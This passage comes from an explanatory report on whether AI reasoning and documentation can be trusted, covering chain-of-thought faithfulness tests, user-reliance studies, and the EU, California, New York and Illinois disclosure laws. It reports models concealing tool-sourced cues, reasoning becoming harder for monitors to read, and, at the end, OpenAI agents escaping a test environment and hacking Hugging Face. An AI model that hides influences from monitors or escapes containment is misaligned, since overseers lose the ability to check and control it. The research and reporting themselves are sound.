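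All 15 models disclosed less when the cue came from a tool than when identical text came from the user. They also disclosed less when they had to infer the preference. The gap between user and tool was 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 and 77 for the larger OLMo model. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close this gap. If the pattern extends to medical notes, a model's reasoning could be least informative about the material the hospital's tool depends on.

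The results also depended on which language model scored the reasoning. A second judge, GPT-5.6-Luna, gave every model a higher disclosure rate than the first, but the main findings held and the models ranked similarly. The differences between conditions are therefore more reliable than the percentages.

### Editing the reasoning

A model can mention a hint without having used it, so some researchers test whether the answer depends on the written reasoning. Lanham and colleagues (2023) shortened the reasoning of Claude models, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it. According to Young, they found that the effect on the answer varied substantially between tasks.

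In the earlier example of a check-up date, a researcher could change "leaves nine" to "leaves eight" and let the model continue. If the date moves from 9 June to 8 June, the answer depends on that step. If it doesn't, the model may have worked out the date internally without using the written step, or it may have corrected the error. A simple version of the test counts the explanation as unfaithful in both cases.

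*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) describes a version for explanations of multiple-choice answers:

1. The model answers a question with its own explanation in the prompt.
2. It edits the explanation as little as possible so that it supports a different answer.
3. In a new session, it answers the same question with the edited explanation.

If the answer changes as intended, the test counts the original explanation as faithful. But a model that follows any argument in its prompt would pass, even if it made up its original explanation after choosing its answer. The test shows that an explanation can sway the model, but not that the original explanation describes how the model first chose its answer.

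A model's ability can also distort these tests. Within one family of models, Lanham and colleagues found that a model with 13 billion parameters depended on its reasoning more than both smaller and larger ones. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* examines whether this pattern holds for other models. One possible reason for the pattern is that a large model can answer many of the questions without writing out its reasoning, while a very small one gains little from reasoning. Both would give the same answers when the reasoning is removed, and so would seem unfaithful.

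### Is an incomplete explanation unfaithful?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that the cue test treats every omission as unfaithfulness. A network's computation is spread over many parts that work at once, so any readable account of it has to leave things out. They first reproduced the usual result with three small models, which failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of the cases where it had changed their answer.

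They then ran two other tests on the explanations that had failed the cue test. In one, they replaced the entire reasoning text with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. In the other, they adjusted the model's parameters to make it unlearn a single reasoning step, then checked whether its answer without written reasoning changed. For every task and hint, at least half of the Llama-3.2-3B explanations they could test by unlearning passed. Gemma 3 4B did better on the dots test and worse on the unlearning test. The disagreement between tests supports their doubts about the cue test, but also makes a pass on any other single test less reassuring.

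They reasoned that if an omission is due to compression, the hint should turn up when the model explains itself again. They generated many outputs per question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* hint-following outputs would mention the hint. With a professor's hint, this chance reached almost 90% for the Gemma model at *k* = 16 but stayed below 50% for the other two models. Extra attempts hardly raised it when the hints were in metadata or visual marks.

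The Gemma figure offers little reassurance to someone who reads only one explanation. If each explanation has a 10% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 mentions it is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. A developer could generate and search all 16, but a doctor who reads one would miss the hint nine times out of ten.

Zaman and Srivastava also found that a hint can affect the answer through the written reasoning without being mentioned there. They separated the part of the hint's effect that passed through the text from the part that bypassed it, and some of the effect did pass through the text. For example, a professor's opinion might lead the model to write only about the evidence for B, and that evidence might then lead it to choose B. The text would be a real cause of the answer, but a reader would not learn from it that the professor's opinion had influenced the model.

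### Reasoning as evidence

METR defends reasoning text on more practical grounds. Like Nanda, it expects the text to be most informative when the model needs it as a scratchpad. In the usual cue test, the cue states the answer outright, so the model can use it without writing any reasoning. METR made the cues harder to use, for instance by hiding the answer in a calculation. It also replaced multiple-choice questions with mathematics problems that each model had failed in all ten attempts without a cue, so a correct answer was very unlikely to be a lucky guess.

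METR also relaxed the definition of faithfulness. If the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", a model might write that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then add 7 and answer 23. This output gives a false source but shows every step, so METR counts it as faithful in the relaxed sense. Among 21,272 outputs where the models needed written reasoning to use the clue, METR found only three that might have hidden both the steps and the clue.

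A second model then judged from the problem, the reasoning and the answer whether the first had used a clue. It recognised 99.3% of the outputs that had used one, and did almost as well when the clue was trivial. It also correctly cleared 96.2% of the outputs that hadn't used one. These rates are high, but if only 100 of 10,000 outputs used a clue, the second model would catch about 99 of them and raise about 376 false alarms. Only about one alarm in five would be real, so someone would still have to check each case.

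METR's conditions were artificial because its prompts pushed models to use the clues, and the newest model it tested was Claude Opus 4. METR also warns that simple influences, such as a job applicant's race or a user's opinion, may not appear in the text. When a model writes a discharge letter, its reasoning should be more useful to read when it reconciles two conflicting drug lists than when it copies a dose.

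Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ask whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. If a model says that it diagnosed heart disease because of a patient's age, an observer should be better at predicting its answer for a younger patient. The researchers had other models make such predictions with and without the explanation and measured the share of the possible improvement:

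$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

Here *A* is the share of correct predictions. If it rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 points, or 30%. For 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also improved predictions more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that models have some information about their own decision-making that outsiders lack.

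However, 5–15% of the explanations misled all five predicting models. GPT-5.2, for example, had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and women.

The test used yes-or-no questions about cases with a few listed features, which are much simpler than a discharge letter. A good prediction also doesn't prove that the explanation describes how the model reached its answer. Someone who believed Claude's account of carrying the 1 would correctly predict its answers to many other sums.

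Mayne and colleagues think that cue tests will become uninformative because stronger models will stop making the errors that these tests detect. They quote Anthropic, which wrote in its document for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it lacked "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". Gema and colleagues' results suggest that cue tests are still informative, since even the largest model they tested, with 1.6 trillion parameters, disclosed less when the cue came from a tool.

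### Newer models may be harder to read

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommended monitoring models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour but warned that developers' design decisions could make this impossible. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) suggests that this was not an isolated case. Models that predict text better, and models with certain architectural changes, can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can also give a model more control over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI calls these abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability but expects more capable models to be harder to monitor. If so, METR's finding will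 apply to fewer tasks over time, because it depends on models needing to write out their reasoning.

Results can differ greatly between models from the same developer. According to *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, Claude Mythos Preview's outputs departed from its written reasoning far more often than Claude Opus 4.6's did in one of Anthropic's tests. Anthropic later said that Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning reflected its subsequent behaviour well.

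More reasoning text doesn't always help a checker. Exame reports a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which one model looked for violations in records of another model's actions. The first model missed more violations when it could also read the other model's full reasoning. OpenAI's system card, which includes the result, doesn't explain why.

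## Whether documents and explanations help people judge outputs

Extra text can also mislead human checkers. A fluent reason for "continue aspirin" may make a doctor more willing to accept the sentence, whether or not it is right. Even a faithful explanation helps her only if she can use it to tell whether the sentence is right. Researchers test whether extra information helps by having people judge a model's answers with and without it and counting how often they reach the right answer.

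### Why more trust is not the goal

According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), researchers who study how people work with machines distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a choice. Liao and Wortman Vaughan argue that trust should rise only when a system deserves it. The matching goal for reliance, called appropriate reliance, is to accept an output when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.

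Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient's record contains an instruction to stop aspirin. The user either accepts the answer or gives the opposite one. Let *p* be the share of the model's answers that are right, *a* the share of right answers that the user accepts, and *b* the share of wrong answers that the user accepts. Then

$$\text{user's accuracy} = p\,a + (1-p)(1-b)$$

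With an explanation, the user accepts 90% of right answers instead of 80%, and 70% of wrong answers instead of 40%.

| Share of the model's answers that are right | User's accuracy without the explanation | User's accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 76% | 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78% |
| 60% | 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 72% | 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 66% |

In both rows, the explanation makes the user worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Her accuracy rises in the first row only because the model is right so often that the additional right answers she accepts outnumber the additional wrong ones. If the model were right 75% of the time, the explanation would leave her accuracy unchanged.

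An explanation can improve users' overall accuracy while also leading them to accept more wrong answers. If the model in the first row answers 1,000 questions, the explanation leads the user to accept 80 more right answers but also 60 more wrong ones. A doctor who rejects a correct dose loses a minute looking it up, but accepting a wrong one may harm the patient. A hospital should therefore ask for the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers as well as overall accuracy.

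### Early experiments

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested whether explanations help a person and a program do better together than either could alone. They noted that earlier studies had found a benefit only when the program was more accurate than the people, a situation in which anything that makes people agree with the program more often will raise their scores. They therefore used a program about as accurate as the participants, on three datasets. People did better with the program's help, but explanations didn't increase the benefit. They only made people more likely to accept the program's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

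*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found a similar problem with language models. In the study, 80 crowdworkers checked factual claims using a model's explanations or a search engine. They relied too much on the explanations when these were wrong. The paper concluded that explanations may not be a reliable replacement for reading the passages a search retrieves. Each group had only 16 people, and the models are now very old, but larger and later studies have found the same effect.

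### "I'm not sure, but"

If explanations tend to persuade people, a warning might make them more careful. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions that few lay people could answer. The researchers adapted real Microsoft Copilot responses and showed them to most participants as answers from a fictional search engine. Half of the answers were wrong. In one group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and in another, half began with an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but it seems". Everyone could also search the web.

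People who saw a search engine's answers without hedges got 63.9% of the questions right. First-person hedges raised this to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges raised it to 67.9%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But people who saw no answers from the search engine did best, with 74.2%. They reported doing their own web search for 92.9% of the questions, compared with 19.1% for people who saw unhedged answers.

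The poor result for the search engine depends on how often it was wrong. When it was right, people who saw its unhedged answers were correct 88.5% of the time, compared with 77.9% for people without it. When it was wrong, the figures were 33.0% and 64.7%. If those rates held for a better search engine, it would help people once it was right more than about 75% of the time.

The first-person hedges made people more accurate but less keen to use the system. On a five-point scale, people who saw the hedges rated their desire to use it at 2.91 on average, compared with 3.25 for people who saw none. A company that judged the design by customers' trust would have removed the hedges.

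The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so a hedge didn't indicate whether the answer was right. The hedges probably worked by making people more careful in general. When the search engine was wrong, people in the first-person group were correct 52.0% of the time if the answer had a hedge. Even without a hedge, they were correct 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw hedges.

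A hedge that reflects the model's real uncertainty should help more. Steyvers and colleagues tested this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). People who read a model's default explanations overestimated its accuracy. For three models, the researchers then worded each explanation to match the model's own confidence. Readers' confidence moved closer to the models' actual accuracy, although it generally remained less accurate than the models' confidence. Readers also got better at placing more confidence in right answers than in wrong ones. This method can't help with mistakes the model makes confidently.

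Small differences in how an answer expresses confidence, which a developer might treat as a matter of style, can greatly affect whether people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), 4% of people relied on an answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% on one that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% on one that began "I'm quite sure it's".

Other warnings have had mixed results. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson in which 400 people solved logic problems and estimated quantities from images. The researchers tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain tokens, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each reduced overreliance in at least some set-ups, but they generally didn't improve appropriate reliance. This can happen when a warning also leads people to reject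 more correct answers. In some conditions, people even became more confident after wrongly accepting or rejecting the advice.

### Links and contradictions

A warning tells readers to check an answer but doesn't help them do it, while links to sources do help. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) compared links with explanations. They gave 308 people in the United States eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional model called Theta, which was right half the time. The answer appeared alone, with an explanation, with three links, or with both.

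The first three columns of figures below follow from the experiment. The last column applies the same acceptance rates to a model that is right 90% of the time.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy if the model is right 50% of the time | Accuracy if it is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
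| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Links alone increased acceptance of right answers by 6 percentage points and reduced acceptance of wrong ones by 10. People often accepted wrong answers, partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong.

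The order changes for a model that is right 90% of the time, with the combination doing best and explanations doing better than links. The calculation assumes that people would treat a more accurate model the same way, and it counts accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one as equally bad. People given only links still accept the fewest wrong answers, so links alone could be the better choice for drug doses even when the model is very accurate.

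Some of Theta's explanations contradicted its wrong answers. For example, it answered "yes" to the question about Brazil but then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for South America. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained contradictions, and those questions may have differed in other ways. But if contradictions do make people more suspicious, a model's errors could be harder to notice when its explanations are more consistent.

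Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link. When the model was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them. People who click may be more careful, so the links may not account for the whole difference. Even after clicking, people accepted the wrong answer more often than not. Opening links also roughly doubled the time per question.

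*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found similarly low rates of checking among users of real products. ChatGPT's users checked references the most, but they clicked on only about 12% and hovered over about 22%. Users were highly satisfied even with products whose references were less accurate.

Unopened links can therefore reassure people without informing them. When Theta gave a wrong answer, adding links raised people's confidence in their own response from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale, although fewer than a third of them answered correctly. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites other evidence that citations can increase trust even when they support the answer poorly. Links probably help less in everyday use than in the Theta experiment, where they were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Agnoli and colleagues estimated that the pages cited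 in Google's health answers supported only about 57% of the statements they were cited for.

More detailed evidence doesn't necessarily change what people do either. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that matches each claim in an answer about research papers with the evidence for it. The 26 participants trusted the model less than they did with an ordinary interface, a medium-sized effect (0.44 standard deviations), but there was no significant change in how much they relied on its answers. Time pressure may have been one reason, since several participants did little editing. The study could also have missed a modest improvement because it had so few participants.

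### Does it help to read the model's reasoning?

A chain of thought gives a reader more to check than a short explanation, but the reader may not understand it well enough to check it. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. They chose people who knew some physics, chemistry and mathematics but probably couldn't solve the problems. Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

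| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues found that full reasoning raised people's acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and did not change their acceptance of wrong ones. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that reasoning text persuades people to accept answers whether or not they are right. That conclusion fits one-sided arguments better, because they raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points. With full reasoning, the share of accepted answers that were wrong fell from 47.3% to 41.9%, although the paper reports an increase in this measure,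 which it calls "false trust".

They recommend showing arguments on both sides, which produced the lowest acceptance of wrong answers. The idea is promising, but each group had only 25 people, so each figure for wrong answers is based on about 100 judgements and a difference of 7 points could easily be chance. People were also equally accurate with two-sided arguments and with full reasoning when the model was right half the time. With a more accurate model, people who read the full reasoning would do better overall, although they would still accept more of the errors.

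Participants' opinions were a poor guide to what helped them. They rated one-sided arguments as helpful for understanding how the model had reached its answer 83.0% of the time, although another model had written these arguments afterwards. They rated the full reasoning as helpful only 56.5% of the time. When they found it helpful, they accepted more of the answers (86.7%, compared with 35.6% when they didn't) but judged fewer correctly (55.8%, compared with 66.7%).

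*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) also found a gap between what people liked and what helped them. The researchers recruited 50 people in university classes and showed them reasoning by GPT-5 in six formats. They planted an error in some of the texts, such as a wrong sum or a false premise.

The most popular format, with 26% of the votes, set out a plan and then carried it out. Plain step-by-step reasoning got 22%. Participants found the planted error in 57.1% of the flawed texts in the planned format and 95.5% of those in the plain one. They also reported errors in 19.2% of the correct texts in the planned format and 7.7% of those in the plain one.

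The difference in false alarms is weak evidence, since five false alarms in 26 texts against two in 26 would be enough to produce it. The difference in finding errors is harder to explain by chance. However, the researchers planted errors in factual questions for only two of the six formats, so the formats weren't tested in quite the same way. Participants also knew they were looking for errors, unlike most people who read a model's reasoning.

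### When checking takes less effort

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) that people decide how much to check by weighing the effort against the benefit. On this view, an explanation reduces overreliance if reading it is easier than doing the task without it. In their experiments, explanations reduced overreliance when the task was hard. When the explanations were harder to understand, people used them less and again relied too much on the program. Overreliance also fell when people could earn a bonus for doing the task properly.

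Several of the later results fit this account. A reader can easily notice that 213 million isn't two-thirds of 430 million. She can also compare an answer with a linked source, whereas an explanation without sources only adds more statements from the same model. Lim and colleagues' participants found the most errors in the format they rated easiest to understand, plain step-by-step reasoning.

The low rates of clicking are harder to interpret. Theta's participants earned a flat $3.75, so they gained nothing by being right, and the theory predicts that most of them wouldn't bother to check. But someone could explain almost any result by claiming afterwards that checking took too much effort or brought too little benefit. To rule this out, researchers have to measure the effort separately. Vasconcelos and colleagues did so by offering people a choice between money and an easier set-up. People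 would give up money for explanations that were easier to understand.

*Verification Without Distrust* (2026) points out that checking takes less effort with a chatbot than with older decision aids, because users can look up a fact, generate another answer or ask the model to explain itself. It suggests that checking may become a routine that doesn't depend on how much people trust the model. A preliminary study by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues suggests that easy checks aren't always effective. They encouraged 16 people to ask ChatGPT follow-up questions, and in 44 of 47 tasks the participants' final answers didn't change. In 11 cases, participants answered correctly although ChatGPT had been wrong, and in seven of these they had checked its sources.

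Designers can also use "cognitive forcing", which makes people stop and think before they accept advice. According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, this may reduce overreliance but create more work. For example, a tool that drafts discharge letters could ask the doctor to enter the patient's current dose of a blood thinner before it shows the draft. Doctors would probably resent doing this for every drug, so it might be practical only for the most dangerous ones.

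A link that opens the record at the right line would make the other statements in the letter much quicker to check, but links don't reveal omissions. A list of drugs that are in the record but not in the draft would help the doctor spot a missing drug more than any explanation of what the draft contains.

### From online volunteers to doctors

Almost all of these participants were lay people who answered a few questions in a short session. Kim, Liao and colleagues, whose participants took about 20 minutes, warn that people may behave differently when asking about their own symptoms or using a system repeatedly. The researchers deliberately chose questions that their participants couldn't answer. A doctor, by contrast, knows a lot about the subject and may have met the patient. She is also responsible for the letter but may have only a minute or two to read it.

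Which kind of explanation helps may depend on a person's expertise. When participants in Palod and colleagues' study said they knew the answer to a problem immediately, they judged 80.0% of the model's answers correctly without any explanation, 79.2% with a summary of the reasoning and 63.6% with the full reasoning. When they said they couldn't solve the problem, the full reasoning seemed to raise their accuracy from 46.7% to 58.9%. Participants knew the answer immediately for only a small number of problems, so the drop to 63.6% is only weak evidence that long reasoning can distract someone who already knows the answer.

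Errors can also be more common in experiments than in practice, because researchers often make half of the answers wrong to see how people respond. A doctor who uses a good tool may read dozens of correct drafts before an incorrect one, and by then she may have stopped looking closely. Experiments with eight questions are too short to measure this decline in attention.

The studies of professionals described earlier didn't directly test whether documents and explanations help people judge outputs. Clinicians in Groningen compared a model's summaries with doctors' versions, but this doesn't show whether citations or warnings would have helped them find errors. The closest evidence comes from the exploratory study in which 30 programmers worked faster when a tool highlighted code they were likely to edit. A hospital could test whether links to the notes help its doctors by planting errors in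 some practice drafts and counting how many errors they leave in and how many correct statements they change, with and without the links.

### Do people decide better after reading a model card?

The evidence on documents is much thinner. Crisan and colleagues thought that standard model cards mainly suited people with expertise in machine learning or language processing. In *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), they asked 30 people to think aloud while using standard cards or interactive versions, which let readers explore the documentation and try the model themselves. They used the sessions and interviews to identify themes such as understandability, scepticism, trust and safety, and to write guidelines for designers. Such a study can show what confuses readers, but it doesn't measure whether an interactive card leads them to choose a more suitable model.

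Other studies of cards also don't show that developers, buyers or auditors make better decisions with a card than without one. Pushkarna and colleagues described how two teams learned about their own datasets while writing Data Cards, but this is evidence about writers and reviewers more than buyers. The study that linked more detailed cards to more downloads measured how many people chose a model, not whether it suited them.

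Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, argue that a company should first decide who will read a report and what decision it should inform. They borrow the idea of material information from financial reporting, where a fact is material if leaving it out could reasonably be expected to influence the main readers' decisions. For example, an AI system's benchmark scores may be material to a customer but are unlikely to mean much to an investor. They give no data on readers. Both also have an interest in the subject, since Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which has published recommendations on disclosure, and Allison-Hope has Partnership on AI as a client.

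Their definition could still be the basis for an experiment. Researchers could ask hospital buyers to choose between the two letter tools compared earlier, where the better choice depends on how many letters the hospital translates. They could show some buyers only the overall error rates and others the full breakdown, then count how many in each group choose the tool that suits their hospital.

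## Whether disclosure makes developers answerable

A hospital buyer who sees the full breakdown of error rates can choose the better letter tool, but she can't make its developer explain the errors or fix them. By Bovens's definition, a developer is accountable only if some forum can question it, judge its conduct and impose consequences. Lawmakers in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have tried to create such forums by requiring developers to disclose information. Each law could fail because the information never reaches an authority, or because the authority can't ask for more, has no standard for judging the answers, or has no penalty large enough to affect a rich company.

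### Documents under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act requires different documents for different readers. Article 53 covers developers of general-purpose models, a category close to foundation models. They must keep technical documentation and give it on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, which supervises these models within the European Commission. Annex XI lists what it must contain, including the model's architecture, training process, data and energy consumption. Annex XII describes a separate set of documents for companies that build the model into their own products, so that they understand what it can and can't do. Developers must also publish a summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template. Developers of open models don't have to produce the first two sets unless the model may pose "systemic" risks.

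In 2025, the Commission received a Code of Practice that explains how to comply. Its documentation form combines the two annexes and shows who is entitled to see each answer.

In Groningen, these rules would oblige OpenAI to inform Epic. They give the hospital no right to the same documents, because it only uses the product. Developers also have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025, such as GPT-4o.

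Stricter duties apply to models with systemic risks, which normally means those that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. METR (2026) has compared these duties with the American laws. Under the Code, a developer sends the AI Office its framework for assessing risks and deciding which are acceptable. Before putting a model on the EU market, the developer also submits a report that justifies accepting that model's risks. It should usually engage independent evaluators for each new model, and the Code recommends giving them at least 20 business days of access before release.

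Developers must also report serious incidents. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. If a patient died because a letter omitted a blood thinner, the developer might have to report the death, but only if it learned of the death and its model's role. A final report must include the root cause.

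The public receives much less, because developers need to publish summaries of the framework and the model report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's safety chapter. Meta has not, so it must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to enforce these duties through its AI Office. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By December 2026 it had held these powers for only four months, which is too short to judge how firmly it will use them.

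### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

According to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers*, a large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" on ten topics and comply with it. The topics include the thresholds for deciding whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how the developer reduces such risks, whether outsiders assess them, and how it protects unreleased parameters from theft. The developer must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version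 and its reasons within 30 days.

SB 53 leaves these thresholds to each company but makes the company's own policy binding, so a company that promises a strict test and then skips it has broken the law.

The law firm Latham & Watkins sets out the definition of catastrophic risk, which is narrow. A model must be able to contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as expert-level help with a chemical weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from human control. A letter tool that left out blood thinners for years could injure more than 50 patients without meeting this definition.

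When a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a transparency report. The report must give the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions on use and a way to contact the developer. Large developers must also describe their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. System cards and model cards that already contain this information meet the requirement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), another law firm. Some documents that laboratories used to write voluntarily can therefore now fulfil a legal duty.

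Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025). They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. Readers can see that information is missing, but they can't check whether it deserved protection.

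Some information goes only to the state. Under the text the California Legislature passed, large developers send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. All frontier developers must also tell the office about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must explain why the incident qualifies and say whether it involved internal use of the model, according to Mayer Brown (2025). The office will produce its first annual report on these incidents after 1 January 2027, according to a California Legislature analysis, but the report will contain only anonymous totals and similar information.

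The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with their frameworks. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. The rule therefore covers some false answers that surveys of documents can't detect. It doesn't cover what Anthropic falsely said about the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, because that didn't concern catastrophic risk.

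California's Attorney General can ask a court for up to $1 million per violation, but private citizens can't sue a company for failing to comply, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). For a company that only just counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

Another Californian law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI released since January 2022 to post documentation about their training data on their websites, according to the California Legislature's digest of SB 53. The duty doesn't depend on a company's revenue or the size of its model, so it applies to many more developers than SB 53 does. But AB 2013 appoints no authority to check the documentation and sets no penalty of its own.

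### New York's deadline and Illinois's auditors

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is very similar to SB 53. METR points out that RAISE requires a more detailed framework and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The reports go to the state's Department of Financial Services. New York also combines incident reporting with an oversight office, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026).

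In July 2026, Illinois became the third state with such a law, SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as closely following California's model. Its main addition is an annual audit by an independent third party, starting in 2028. No other American jurisdiction required such an audit when the governor signed the bill.

The auditor must understand frontier-model safety and have no financial interest in the developer, and the auditor's pay can't depend on its findings. The developer must provide all the material the auditor reasonably needs, but can require the auditor to read it on site and keep it confidential. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, and the state can ask for the full version.

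Illinois auditors will have to establish whether a developer wrote, published and followed its framework and issued the required reports. METR stresses that the law doesn't require them to judge whether the models are safe. For example, a developer's framework might commit it to running ten tests before every release. An auditor can find out whether the developer ran all ten, but the developer passes even if the tests were too easy to reveal anything.

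The table compares the laws at each step from disclosure to consequence.

| Law | Who receives information | How the authorities can learn more | What they judge it against | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | AI Office, companies that build on the model, the public | Demand documents; test the model | The Act, with the Code as a guide | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; restriction or withdrawal of the model |
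| SB 53 (California) | The public; Office of Emergency Services | The Attorney General's general powers of investigation | The developer's own framework; the Act's reporting duties; the ban on misleading statements | Up to $1 million per violation |
| AB 2013 (California) | The public | No special power | The Act's list of required information | No penalty of its own |
| RAISE Act (New York) | The public; Department of Financial Services | A state oversight office | A more detailed framework, also the developer's own; the Act's reporting duties | Similar to California |
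| SB 315 (Illinois) | The public; the state's emergency agency and Attorney General | An annual audit; access to the full audit report | The developer's own framework; the Act's reporting duties | Similar to California |

The American laws are weakest in the fourth column, because the developer writes much of the standard that the authorities apply to it.

### Two accusations of broken promises

Outsiders have already tried to hold OpenAI to its framework. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex without following its own safety commitments, which SB 53 had made binding a month earlier. OpenAI had classified the model as capable enough to potentially facilitate significant cyber harm.

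The group made a second allegation in September, when OpenAI released its Astra models. The group said OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

Without published commitments, the Midas Project would have had nothing to compare OpenAI's conduct with. SB 53 also turned what would once have been an embarrassment into a possible violation of the law. But the group can't sue OpenAI under SB 53, so it can only publish its case and hope that the Attorney General acts. When he sued OpenAI in November, he did so under other laws.

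### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the model-sharing website Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion first, on 16 July, three days after the last activity its investigators recorded. OpenAI acknowledged its models' involvement later that month and published a fuller account on 26 August. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI attributed the breach mainly to an internal research model with reduced safeguards and called it a "warning shot".

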